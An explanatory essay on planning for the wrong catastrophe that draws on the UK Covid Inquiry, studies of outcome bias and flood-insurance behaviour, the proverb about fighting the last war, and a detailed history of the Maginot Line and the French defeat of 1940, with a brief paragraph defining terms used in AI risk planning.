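# Preparing for the Wrong Catastrophe: Mistaken Scenarios in War, Pandemic, Finance and AI Planning

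## What counts as preparing for the wrong scenario

Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its governments had planned for influenza, but a coronavirus caused the 2020 pandemic.

A *scenario* is a specific account of how a disaster would unfold, which planners use as the basis for preparation. It specifies, for example, how many people fall ill and how fast, which border the enemy crosses, or which institutions lose their funding first. A scenario is different from a forecast, at least on paper. British risk assessors grouped each set of risks around one "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible example that they intended "as a scenario, not a prediction". In practice, people tend to lose sight of the distinction. Hallett recounts that Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British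 response to the 2009–10 swine flu, was already uneasy that people would read the worst case as a prediction. And a ministry that buys equipment for only one scenario is betting on that scenario, whatever caveats its staff attached.

A scenario rests on *planning assumptions*, which are claims about the future that a plan depends on. The term comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. Its definition of an assumption deliberately leaves out truth, because people will insist that a judgement about the future is a plain fact. Its example is the claim that the Russian army would be the most significant military threat to the United States. Many assumptions also go unstated, and planners notice them only afterwards. Dewar and colleagues list "The enemy cannot possibly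 approach by that route" among the deadly ones.

Most assumptions do not matter much. A *load-bearing* assumption is one whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. The RAND team examined the Army's concept for future operations, which assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations. The Army had spent a great deal on being able to do so, but its operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The Army also assumed, without writing it down, that its long-range weapons would be effective. If they were not, the concept would be in serious trouble. A *vulnerable* assumption is one that plausible events could make false within the period planned for. An assumption is dangerous when it is both load-bearing and vulnerable. Every plan depends on the sun rising tomorrow, but planners need not worry about that assumption because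 it is not vulnerable.

A *scenario mismatch* is a difference between the planned-for and the actual disaster that makes the preparation less effective. Harmless differences don't count, because no disaster matches its scenario in every detail. If a hospital rehearses for a train crash and then receives the victims of a bus crash, there is no mismatch, because the same surgeons, blood and beds serve both. But a town that builds a levee against its river has a mismatch if the flood comes down from the hills behind the houses, because the levee is on the wrong side of the town.

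*Transfer* is the share of a preparation's value that remains when a different disaster comes. If the levee would have prevented £100 million of damage in a river flood but prevents only £10 million in the hill flood, its transfer is 10 per cent. If it traps water and adds to the damage, its transfer is negative. The town's sirens and boats work about as well in either flood. A mismatch can therefore ruin one part of a plan and leave the rest useful, so a plan rarely has a single figure for transfer.

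### Other ways for preparation to fail

Preparations can also fail when the expected disaster happens. People may do too little. Northern Ireland's Department of Health warned in its 2018/19 risk register that inadequate planning could leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency, but then took too little action. People may also leave a sound plan unused, as when a hospital fits its beds with rails to prevent falls and a nurse leaves one down. Or they may carry out a sound plan badly, as when the nurse raises the rail but does not latch it.

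A failure counts as a mismatch only if the preparation would have worked against the disaster it was meant for. If it would have failed there too, a better scenario would not have saved it. Real cases are often mixed. Hallett judged the UK ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, "let alone" the one that struck, which suggests that planning for influenza explains only part of the damage. The Inquiry's later reports support this. Healthcare Management's *UK did 'too little, too late', says Covid Inquiry* reports that the second criticised the governments' conduct during the pandemic, describing their response as often "too little, too late". Hospitals would have struggled with influenza too, because the health systems were already stretched beyond capacity when the pandemic began, according to the Homecare Association's (2026) summary of the third report.

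### Where a mismatch comes from

Sometimes planners consider several possible disasters, prepare for one, and by chance another happens. For example, which virus next crosses from animals to people does not depend on what a health ministry has stockpiled.

Preparing against an opponent is different, because the opponent can look at the preparation and attack where it is weak. The standard example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built along its border with Germany before the Second World War. A fort makes an attack on its stretch of border less attractive, and so makes an attack somewhere else more likely.

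The remaining source is activity moving outside the protected area, usually because the protection comes with costs or restrictions. This can happen without any hostile intent. For example, governments insure bank deposits and regulate the banks that take them. Borrowing and lending then grow at firms that do much the same business outside those rules, and a panic can start there, as it did in 2007–2008.

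Opponents going around a defence and business drifting away from it are both cases of *displacement*, in which preparation causes a threat to move somewhere the preparation doesn't cover. Displacement deserves its own name because it undermines predictions based on past frequencies. Such predictions work tolerably well for chance disasters, even after planners have acted, but when people respond to the plan, the old frequencies describe a world without it. For example, a general who counts past invasions across a stretch of border learns where enemies came while it was open. Strengthening the same defence further doesn't prevent displacement and may push the threat away faster.

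The word "because" in the definition is a causal claim and needs evidence. An attacker may have preferred the other route all along, and lending may have moved because of technology or tax. In those cases the mismatch is still real, but the preparation did not cause it. Displacement is also not always a failure for the defender. A planner may have wanted to force the attacker onto a longer and worse route, provided that route was guarded.

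### Why a bad outcome does not prove a bad plan

Planners have to choose which disaster to prepare for before they know which one is coming, so a failed defence doesn't prove that they chose badly. Suppose one danger is four times as likely as another and there is only enough money to prepare for one. Other things equal, preparing for the likelier danger is correct, but it will look wrong the one time in five that the other danger happens instead.

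People are bad at judging a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of decisions made under uncertainty, with the probabilities and the result. The students had all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so the result gave them no reason to rate the decision higher or lower. In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from +3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students saw this case twice, well apart in the sequence, and rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and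 −0.05 when the man died. When the last eight students were asked whether the result ought to count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

The fifth experiment is more striking because the better result went with the worse decision. The participants, 111 members of a class on decision making, imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with each to receive $20 if the card was red. One deck held 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other, the "mystery deck", held an unknown mixture. In one version, the student draws from the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching is a mistake after a win, since a red card is some evidence that the mystery deck has more red cards, but it is sensible after a loss. The class judged the switch the other way round. When the student had won, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them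 again and one became less willing; when the student had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

These were small samples of students, but the basic effect has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, put the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. On the same scale, the decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. They tested a single scenario, and no group read the case without an ending, so the experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. Most of these participants, unlike the seven students, thought that the outcome *should* count, with an average answer above 4 on a scale of 5. This makes the effect harder to dismiss as carelessness, since many people seem to hold judging by results as a principle they would defend. Even the 44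 who thought the outcome should not count rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

The bias works in both directions. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) point out that people also think well of unwise decisions that happen to end well. This is probably the more dangerous direction for disaster planning, because a reckless plan that succeeds by luck earns praise, or at least avoids scrutiny. As Baron and Hershey remark, governments seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Outsiders therefore study mostly failed plans in detail.

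Outcomes are still evidence about the quality of a decision. If an observer knows nothing else, a crashed space shuttle is a decent reason to suspect a bad decision somewhere. An outcome can also be a clue to things the decision maker knew and the observer does not. A long run of outcomes reveals the odds, but planners for pandemics and wars see very few outcomes. A single failure is therefore a reason to examine their records, but weak evidence of whether they had the odds right.

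Baron and Hershey advise going through the decision again from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. For a failed disaster plan, that means looking in the files for what the planners could have known and what they would have had to give up to cover the alternative.

A plan deserves blame when the alternative was foreseeable and covering it would have taken few resources relative to what it would have protected. If the alternative was foreseeable but covering it would have removed the defence against a more likely danger, the planners made a defensible choice that turned out badly. If nobody could reasonably have thought of it, they were unlucky. An alternative counts as foreseeable if it belonged on a list of plausible events, even if nobody predicted it. Dewar and colleagues likewise define a planning failure as a failure to identify "foreseeable" events, and they leave the choice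 of precautions to the organisation's leaders. Planners may therefore be at fault for missing an event, and leaders for not covering it. Where displacement is possible, what was foreseeable also includes what the planners could have known about how others would react to the plan.

Both questions are hard to answer fairly. Hindsight bias complicates the first. It distorts people's estimates of how likely an event was, whereas outcome bias distorts their verdict on a decision even when the probabilities are fixed. Fischhoff found in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* that people who learn an outcome rate it as more likely and overestimate what they would have known without being told. The best protection is to rely on what people wrote down before the event, and to check how many other dangers they described with equal confidence.

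The second question is hard to answer because planners can cover a scenario to different degrees. Working through one more scenario on paper takes some analysts a few months, while a second stockpile costs far more, and a defender of the failed plan will cite the cost of the stockpile. Even the paper exercise requires staff who may not be available. Katharine Hammond, who directed the British government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her office "did not realistically have the capacity" to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Hallett held that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had made one on a pandemic scale foreseeable. Both statements can be true, since Hammond's is about capacity and Hallett's is about foreseeability.

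### The vocabulary of AI planning

People who prepare for disasters from advanced artificial intelligence also work from scenarios, and four terms recur in their planning assumptions. *Takeoff* is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, which writers describe by its speed, smoothness and breadth. A *threat model* is an account of who or what causes harm, by what route, and at what stage, for instance a criminal who uses a released model to break into a power company. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. A *lead* is the amount of time by which a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival in AI capability. A plan in which the front-runner slows down to make its systems safe therefore depends on its lead being long enough for that work.

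## Why planners draw on the last disaster

Critics often complain that planners take their scenario from the last disaster. The military version is that generals always prepare to fight the last war. Nobody has established who said it first. The earliest wording that *Proverb Origin* (O'Toole, 2026) lists is from November 1919, when the British journalist Robert Blatchford wrote of the ordinary statesman or military man that "He always prepares for the last war". Over the next ten years, writers applied the line to armies, visiting European statesmen, large fleets and military correspondents. In 1938 someone credited it to Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister in the First World War, who had died nine years earlier. *Generals are always fighting the last war* (Goranson, 2007) quotes a 1936 Washington Post column that includes a harsher version from the military writer Basil Liddell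 Hart, "for the war before the last". In the same discussion, JL cites Winston Churchill, who in 1948 called the line a British joke about the War Office.

The saying that generals always fight the last war was already common before Germany defeated France in 1940, so it can't be a lesson from the Maginot Line, though people now use the Line to illustrate it. It also spread early to other fields. Popik's *Generals always fight the last war* quotes a 1941 banking magazine that compared armies to a banking system that only sets up protection against past experiences.

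The popularity of the saying that generals prepare for the last war is poor evidence that it is true, because people repeat it after defeats and have little reason to mention it when the last war's lessons work. A more exact claim, which we can test, is that planners choosing a scenario give a recent and vivid event more weight than it deserves as evidence. Showing that planners studied the last disaster does not establish this. A town that floods every ten years and prepares for floods is using its evidence properly. A critic has to show how much weight the event deserved and that planners gave it more.

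### How one event comes to dominate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term *availability* for the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. But an event is also easy to recall if it happened recently, if television covered it heavily, or if the person judging was there, and none of these makes it more likely to happen again. A health official who spent months fighting one outbreak can picture another like it in detail, but has no comparable memory of a disease that hasn't appeared yet.

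Availability affects how likely a danger seems. A historical analogy also shapes what planners think the danger is and what they think they should do about it. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) argues that American officials deciding to escalate in Vietnam in 1965 used analogies to work out what kind of situation they faced, what was at stake and which responses might succeed. The Korean War was especially influential. Officials took from it that the United States should resist a communist attack from the north, but also that going too far could bring China into the war, as it had in 1950. According to Khong, this helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and an all-out attack on North Vietnam.

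Politicians surely sometimes choose a policy first and find a historical parallel to sell it afterwards. Khong argues that analogies also shape the choice itself, because officials used the same analogies in private, and the analogies help to explain why they picked one option over others that would have served the same broad aim. The private use is not conclusive evidence, though, since people also justify themselves to colleagues in private.

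In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that people learn most from events that they experienced firsthand, that came early in their adult lives or careers, and that had large consequences for their country. The "last war" an official has in mind may therefore be one from their twenties rather than the most recent one. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), a study of American foreign policy, Ernest May found that policymakers tend to seize on the first parallel that comes to mind, without looking for others or asking where the comparison fails. He thought they could use history with more discrimination by comparing several cases.

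Organisations also have few disasters to learn from. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how they interpret rare events. Members of an organisation need to agree on what an event meant in order to act together, but they also need to get it right, and these needs can conflict. An agency may settle on a simple story about its last crisis because everyone can accept it. Once that story is in its manuals and training courses, new staff learn the conclusion without seeing the doubts behind it. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) similarly describes organisations as learning through routines that depend on their history.

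March and colleagues also discuss ways to learn more from limited experience, such as studying near misses and simulating events that did not happen. Both help, but they still require judgement. If two aircraft nearly collide, one investigator can conclude that the system is dangerous and another that it works, since the pilots avoided the collision.

Timing adds to the effect, because armies buy weapons, write doctrine (their official guidance on how to fight) and train soldiers mostly in peacetime, when planners are looking back at the last war. The historian Brian Linn says in the Stars and Stripes article *Army planners make predictable mistakes, historian says* that the resulting army is usually the wrong one for the next war. But this could happen because planners give the last war too much weight, or just because the next one is hard to predict.

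### An experiment with irrelevant details

Thomas Gilovich tested the analogy mechanism more directly in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He gave students an invented international crisis, in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. The problem was essentially the same in every version, but some versions included incidental details that recalled the Second World War and others included details that recalled Vietnam. In the Second World War versions, for example, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in a room named after Winston Churchill. In the Vietnam versions, refugees fled in small boats and the room was named after Dean Rusk, US secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

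The students who read the Second World War version recommended a more interventionist policy. Yet the groups gave similar answers when Gilovich asked how much the crisis resembled each of the two wars. The details seem to have influenced their advice without changing how closely they thought the crisis resembled either war.

When a president compares a real crisis to Munich, the resemblance might be a good reason to act. The experiment avoids this common difficulty with historical cases because the name of a briefing room is irrelevant to the decision, so any effect it has on the advice is a mistake. The experiment is weaker evidence of how large the problem is outside the classroom. Professional planners have staff, time to argue and something at stake, all of which the students lacked, but they also have much stronger memories of particular wars, and it isn't obvious which difference matters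 more.

### What homeowners do after a flood

Floods allow a better real-world test because they happen often enough to study statistically. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) examined when Americans buy flood insurance. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so owners must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. The government sets the premiums and barely changes them after a flood. Owners can look up their flood zone on detailed public maps. If they had already taken past floods into account, one more flood should have little effect on whether they buy insurance.

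Gallagher compared communities before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007, adjusting for fixed differences between communities and for yearly changes within each state. Before a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person showed no trend. It rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and was 9 per cent above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer statistically detectable. When another flood hit the same place, the pattern repeated.

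This is odd because a flood should cause a small, lasting rise in a careful homeowner's estimate of the risk. In the standard model that Gallagher tested, the estimated chance of a flood in any year is (*S* + α) / (*t* + α + β), where *S* is the number of years with a flood, *t* is the number of years on record, and α and β represent the owner's initial beliefs. Suppose those beliefs are weak enough to ignore, and floods occurred in 8 of the 50 years on record, or 16 per cent. A flood the next year raises the estimate to 9 in 51, or about 17.6 per cent. If floods then continue at their old average rate, the estimate nine years later is still about 17.4 per cent.

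If the owner instead counts each year only 80 per cent as much as the year after it, the owner effectively remembers about five years. A new flood roughly doubles the estimate, from 16 to 33 per cent, and nine years later it has fallen back to about 18. Gallagher found the same pattern in the insurance data, a jump followed by a fairly quick decline. The version of the model that uses the full record fitted the data poorly, and the best-fitting versions all discounted older floods.

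Gallagher also looked at communities that did not flood but shared a local television market with one that did. Flood insurance take-up there rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Stations in markets with a large flood ran over three times as many stories about large floods. Viewers did not respond more when the flood hit the county whose flood history most resembled their own, and distance from the flood made no difference within a market. This is the strongest evidence for the proverb, because people seem to have reacted to news of a flood regardless of what it implied about their own risk.

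Part of this may be because people move house, and newcomers may know nothing about floods from before they arrived. Gallagher built a model in which owners use only the floods from their own years in a county, and 5.5 per cent of residents are new each year. Many versions of the model fit the data even when owners give equal weight to every flood they know about. The evidence on migration is mixed. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, but counties with more newcomers did not respond more strongly to a flood. So the decline may happen because individuals forget floods or because newcomers replace the residents who remember them. Planning offices lose staff too, and it makes little practical difference to them whether their planners forget a disaster or leave.

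The jump in insurance after a flood is not necessarily an overreaction either. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States have no flood insurance. If too few people are insured to begin with, a flood may push them closer to the right decision, and the mistake is dropping the policy several years later. Similarly, planners who are swayed by recent events may underprepare for most of a decade and then prepare about right for a short while.

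In laboratory experiments, a recent loss doesn't always make people more cautious. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses experiments in which people repeatedly choose whether to take a risk that occasionally produces a large loss. Immediately after such a loss, people can behave as if another one has become less likely. The paper's explanation is that people look for similar past runs of outcomes and choose whatever worked best after those. A run containing a rare loss has few precedents. In one illustration, a person who has just had a loss has fewer than five similar experiences to go on, compared with about 44 for someone without a recent loss, and a sample that small probably contains no second loss. People who become less cautious after a loss may therefore still be relying on too few cases.

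### Copying a success and reversing a failure

"Fighting the last war" covers two different mistakes. Planners who think the last response worked may copy it, and planners who think it failed may do the opposite. Jervis emphasised the first, since success encourages people to reuse a policy without asking which circumstances made it work. Popik quotes a 1949 economic variant of the proverb that describes the second, in which the banker Johan Willem Beyen wrote that economists "try to avoid the last crisis". *Fighting the Last War* (2025), on the blog Naval Gazing, notes that armies often decide that everything about their last war was a horrible mistake, never to be repeated.

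The US Army has arguably done both. *Lessons from the Past*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, describes how the Army turned completely from Vietnam to the Soviet threat in the 1970s. The doctrine it eventually produced suited the 1991 Gulf War well. From then until 2002, the services relied mainly on smaller versions of the same scenario, in which a regional power invades an ally and American forces drive it out. Those scenarios left public order and reconstruction to the ally's own government. When the United States removed Iraq's government in 2003, the Army had little useful doctrine for handling those tasks itself.

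The later part of this history looks like copying. The turn away from Vietnam is harder to classify. It could have been an overcorrection, but Soviet forces had modernised while the Army was busy elsewhere, and AUSA presents the change as a response to that danger. It is hard to infer the motive from the Army's purchases, because a wish to forget Vietnam and a justified fear of the Soviet Union would have led it to buy many of the same tanks.

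The proverb about fighting the last war can also become impossible to refute. If it applies both to planners who repeat their last plan and to planners who reverse it, almost anything they do will count as confirmation. The claim can be tested only if it is about how much weight planners give the last disaster. If it is true, we should expect both groups to change their plans by more than the disaster justifies, and a planner who changes very little after a dramatic disaster should count as evidence against it.

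### When the last disaster is the best guide

The simplest defence of planners is that the last disaster may be the best evidence they have. If a hazard is stable, the latest event is one more draw from the same distribution and deserves as much weight as earlier ones. It deserves more weight if the hazard is changing, because it comes from conditions closer to the present. Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk was constant from 1958 to 2007, so he could treat discounting older floods as a departure from using the full record. Choi and colleagues report that disaster-scale floods should become more frequent as the climate warms, which would make some discounting of the old record sensible.

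*Fighting The Last War, and the Next One*, published in American Heritage after the attacks of September 2001, applied the same reasoning to armies. In the age of black powder and sailing ships, weapons changed slowly, so the lessons of the last war generally held. Napoleon was an exception, repeatedly beating opponents who had much the same firearms but fought in the old way. When technology changes quickly, the last war is a worse guide, but so is every earlier war. Planners who give up on the past have to rely on theory, which can also fail. AUSA blames some of the Army's trouble in Iraq on forecasts from the 1990s that information technology would let far fewer soldiers win wars.

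Planners cannot avoid relying on some assumption about how the past resembles the future. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) considers repeated independent draws from a fixed distribution. The "missing mass" is the total probability of all the outcomes that have not come up yet, and the paper proves that no method can reliably estimate it to within a given percentage for every possible distribution. A ministry therefore can't work out from a list of past pandemics alone how likely it is that the next one will be of a new kind. It also needs some theory of how diseases emerge. Using the last disaster as a template is one way to fill that gap, although the record can't confirm that the template is right. British planners did this when they took SARS, the coronavirus outbreak of 2003, as their model for new diseases other than influenza.

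Michael Howard, a British military historian, offered a different defence in a lecture published in 1974 as *Military Science in an Age of Peace*. He compared a peacetime army to a sailor navigating by dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known point. The last war is that point, and the longer the peace lasts, the further off the estimate may be. Small wars elsewhere allow occasional, unreliable corrections. Howard concluded that armed forces will almost certainly have the wrong doctrine when a war begins, and that this matters less than how quickly they can correct it. Their opponents will be wrong too, so the advantage goes to whoever adjusts first. According to a British Academy memoir, he nonetheless believed that military history was the best way to understand war.

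Howard is probably right that planners should spend less effort on predicting the next war exactly and more on being able to change course, but his argument depends on having time to recover. Palazzo notes in *From Moltke to bin Laden* that many countries have lost wars after adopting flawed doctrine. Correction can also be slow, at least in peacetime. According to AUSA, the US Army took 13 years and three versions of its main manual to get its doctrine "right enough" after Vietnam. Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A general can rewrite orders overnight but cannot move a concrete fort, and a health ministry that needs a different kind of mask has to find someone who can make it.

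### Telling bias from reasonable inference

The flood study suggests how to test convincingly for bias. A researcher first estimates how much a new event should have changed people's expectations, then checks how much their behaviour changed and for how long. Such a test can also find that planners were not biased. Gallagher contrasts floods with a study of a cancer cluster, in which people updated their expectations roughly as the full-information model predicts. The cancer cases all fell within three years, whereas the relevant floods were spread over decades. People may use recent evidence well but older evidence poorly.

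This method needs many comparable events, and wars don't provide them. Carpenter (2023), in *Just How Much of History Is Countable*, reports critics' view that wars and protests are not statistical samples, especially when a researcher must assume that one period works like another. There may be no agreed figure for how much the last war should have counted in a single war plan.

Researchers can still look for reactions to things that should not matter, as Gilovich did. They can compare how a government responds to its own disaster and to an equally informative one abroad. If planners can learn as much about a virus from a foreign outbreak as from a domestic one, but change the plan only after the domestic one, something other than evidence is influencing them. But they may learn more about their own country's hospitals from a domestic outbreak, so the comparison has to allow for that.

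Papers that planners wrote before the next disaster can also help show whether they were biased towards the last one. Planners who reasoned well should have recorded why they expected the next disaster to be similar, how it might differ, and which other cases they considered. They should also have changed the plan when one of those reasons stopped being true. Papers showing that they considered only one precedent and kept using it after conditions had changed are good evidence of bias.

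## The Maginot Line and the opponent who adapts

French commanders had expected for years that the Germans would go round the Maginot Line, and planned to meet them in central Belgium with their best troops. The Germans did go round it in May 1940, but their main attack came further south, through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in Luxembourg and southern Belgium. The popular account, in which France built an expensive concrete wall and put its army behind it, leaves out the plan to fight in Belgium.

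### What the Line was for

France paid for most of the forts under laws of 1930 and 1934. The strongest stretch ran along the German border from Longuyon, near Luxembourg, to the Rhine. The largest fort, Hackenberg, had a crew of about a thousand and tunnels up to 96 metres underground. According to Passmore's *What Was The Maginot Line?*, it covered the most direct route from Germany to Paris.

The army wanted the forts mainly to gain time and save manpower. Ng, in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*, describes a force made up largely of conscripts, which needed time to mobilise before it could fight a major war. The forts were to shield the country while it mobilised. They were also supposed to let fewer soldiers hold more ground, which mattered because so few children were born during the First World War that the yearly intake of conscripts in the late 1930s was little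 more than half its normal size. With fewer men needed to hold the line, the best divisions would be free to move.

The forts closed the German border, which left Belgium as an invader's obvious route. The French expected an attack there partly for this reason and partly because Germany had invaded through Belgium in 1914. Fighting in Belgium suited them, since they wanted the battle to be outside their own territory, away from the factories around Lille, and with British and Belgian troops beside them.

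The Line did cover French mobilisation in September 1939, as Karine Varley notes in History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review*, but most of the German army was in Poland at the time, so nobody tested it. The Line was a poor way to save manpower. In 1940, according to Ng, 36 French divisions sat on it opposite about 19 German ones. This is a better criticism than the usual one that the Line cost too much. Ng puts construction costs at about 5.3 billion francs, whereas the government approved 14 billion for a single arms programme in 1936.

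### The plan of 1940

General Maurice Gamelin, the French and supreme Allied commander, had to defend Belgium, which had declared itself neutral in 1936 and would not admit Allied troops before an invasion. His armies could therefore start moving only after the Germans did. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) traces his plan through three versions, each of which took the Allies further from France.

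In September 1939 Gamelin planned to advance to the river Escaut, in western Belgium, and to keep much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims. In November he moved the planned line 65 to 95 kilometres further east, to the river Dyle, and assigned the Seventh Army to its northern end. In March 1940 he added the Breda variant, which would send parts of that army another 48 kilometres, into the Netherlands. The Seventh Army was one of his most mobile forces, and it would now be about 240 kilometres from Sedan, the French town on the river Meuse where the Germans broke through.

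Gamelin did this largely because he believed that Germany outnumbered France and wanted to add 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions to his side. Shuster counts 151 Allied divisions against 135 German ones in May 1940. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, complained that the Breda variant took away his reserve and warned that the main attack might come in the centre. Gamelin replied that abandoning the Netherlands was out of the question.

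The high command put some of its weakest troops in the centre, where the Meuse ran behind the Ardennes. Passmore writes that the fortifications around Sedan were meant only to delay an enemy until reinforcements arrived, and they were in poor condition even for that. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, an extract from a book by the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, describes bunkers without doors or gun shutters, and a 1.5-kilometre stretch without bunkers at the river bend where the Germans would make their main crossing. The division holding the sector consisted mostly of reservists over thirty. It had received 422 mines but had almost none in the ground when the German tanks broke out.

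Germany attacked on 10 May. The Allied armies advanced to the Dyle and towards Breda as planned, and for a few days they thought they were fighting the main German force. On 13 May German infantry crossed the Meuse at Sedan. Tank divisions followed, turned west and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

### The assumptions behind the plan

Gamelin's plan relied on the assumptions that the main attack would come through central Belgium, that the Ardennes could be crossed only slowly, and that there would be time to bring up reserves. He could still recover from misjudging the location if the Germans took as long to cross the Ardennes as he expected. French staff thought an attack there would take at least two weeks to reach the Meuse, which would be long enough to bring troops from elsewhere. But if the Germans crossed quickly, there would be no time,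 and after March 1940 there was hardly any mobile reserve to send.

General André-Gaston Prételat had tested the assumption about speed in 1938. In wartime he was to command the Second Army, which would hold the Sedan sector. He ran an exercise in which a German force of seven divisions, four of them motorised infantry, came through the Ardennes with two tank brigades. The French defence collapsed so completely that people questioned whether to publish the result, in case it hurt morale. Prételat estimated that the Germans would need 60 hours to reach the Meuse and one more day to cross it, and critics accused him of pessimism.

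In 1940 the Germans reached the Meuse at Sedan in about 57 hours. Some accounts give this as the time of the crossing, but 57 hours from dawn on 10 May ends on the afternoon of 12 May, and the infantry crossed a day later. Prételat was therefore close on both the arrival and the crossing. The German staff had made much the same calculation. A passage from Frieser quoted in MilPub (2010) gives one tank division's task as "in three days to the Meuse".

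Prételat's warning is easy to pick out in hindsight, when people have forgotten the incorrect ones, but it deserved more attention than most because he had worked through the terrain and the timetable and would have to command the defense there. The danger was also easy to imagine. Gamelin himself told his allies in October 1939 that he had considered the possibility of a German attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes, turning south behind the Maginot Line. According to Shuster, that possibility never came up in the main planning discussions in November.

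### A forecast that was right until the Germans changed their plan

For months, Gamelin was right about where the Germans intended to attack. Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018) quotes Frieser as saying that the first three drafts of the German plan, from October 1939 to January 1940, all put the main attack in Belgium.

On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft carrying an officer with the attack plans came down near Mechelen, in Belgium. He tried to burn them, but the Belgians captured most of the papers and confirmed they were genuine. Meanwhile General Erich von Manstein had been arguing for a main attack through the Ardennes. Melvin's *Manstein and Sichelschnitt* gives great weight to a breakfast in Berlin on 17 February at which Manstein met Hitler. The army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, then reworked the idea into the final plan.

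It isn't clear how much the accident mattered. HistoryNet argues that without it Germany would almost certainly have used the old plan. Shuster instead emphasises that Hitler found the old plan too predictable, and he might have thought so without the accident. The plan also changed gradually, as successive revisions after January gave more weight to the Ardennes. *L’entraînement de l’armée française pendant l’Entre-deux-guerres et la « drôle de guerre »* (Gué, 2019), a study for the French Army, reports that much of the German army's high command was hostile to the Ardennes attack, which made a risky operation riskier. This opposition suggests that Gamelin had some reason to think the attack unlikely.

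Gamelin's next decision is harder to defend. After January the Allies knew the old German plan, and the Germans knew they had lost it, which gave them a strong reason to change it. Two months later Gamelin sent his reserve towards Breda, relying more heavily on his forecast even though it was now more likely to be wrong.

Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* describes French intelligence reports from mid-March of bridging equipment opposite Luxembourg and growing numbers of tanks opposite southern Belgium. That month Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament, toured the Ardennes front and called the defences at Sedan "rudimentary, not to say embryonic". General Charles Huntziger, then commander of the Second Army, answered that the sector needed no urgent measures. The intelligence was less clear than it looks now, because even more reports pointed to an attack through Switzerland.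 Shuster cites Ernest May, who also wrote *"Lessons" of the Past*, for the view that the French had many of the clues but nobody put them together.

### What historians blame instead

Few specialists now accept the popular account. The Critic's *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?*, a review of Passmore's 2025 history, attributes part of that account's appeal to politics. Supporters of Charles de Gaulle, who had argued for a mobile army before the war, associated the Line with defeatism, while Vichy leaders never blamed it for the defeat. Passmore judges that the French put too many men in the Line, but that it was not in the wrong place and that they did not think it invulnerable.

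He also rejects the idea that a "Maginot mentality" led to disaster. He writes that the advance into Belgium "owed much to a rejection of defensiveness". An army that wanted only to shelter behind concrete would have stayed near its own border, and far fewer of its best troops would have been cut off. Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line*, the page for his research project, adds that fortification was always unpopular in the officer corps.

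Passmore's remark is convincing about the advance but less convincing about the strategy as a whole. Gamelin's armies were to hurry to the Dyle, then hold a line there and wait, perhaps for two years, until the Allies were strong enough to attack. Shuster describes the thinking behind all three versions as planning not to lose. Passmore himself partly blames the Line, saying that its weight in the army's structures hampered the Belgian operation.

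Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster*, which Ng follows closely, puts more weight on doctrine. The French army taught "methodical battle", in which senior commanders closely controlled the pace, objectives and artillery to limit casualties. This could work when a battle went roughly to schedule, but the battle at Sedan did not, and French counterattacks came too late. Gué describes heavy tank battalions that were ready on the afternoon of 14 May to attack the weakly defended flank of the German breakthrough but never received the order.

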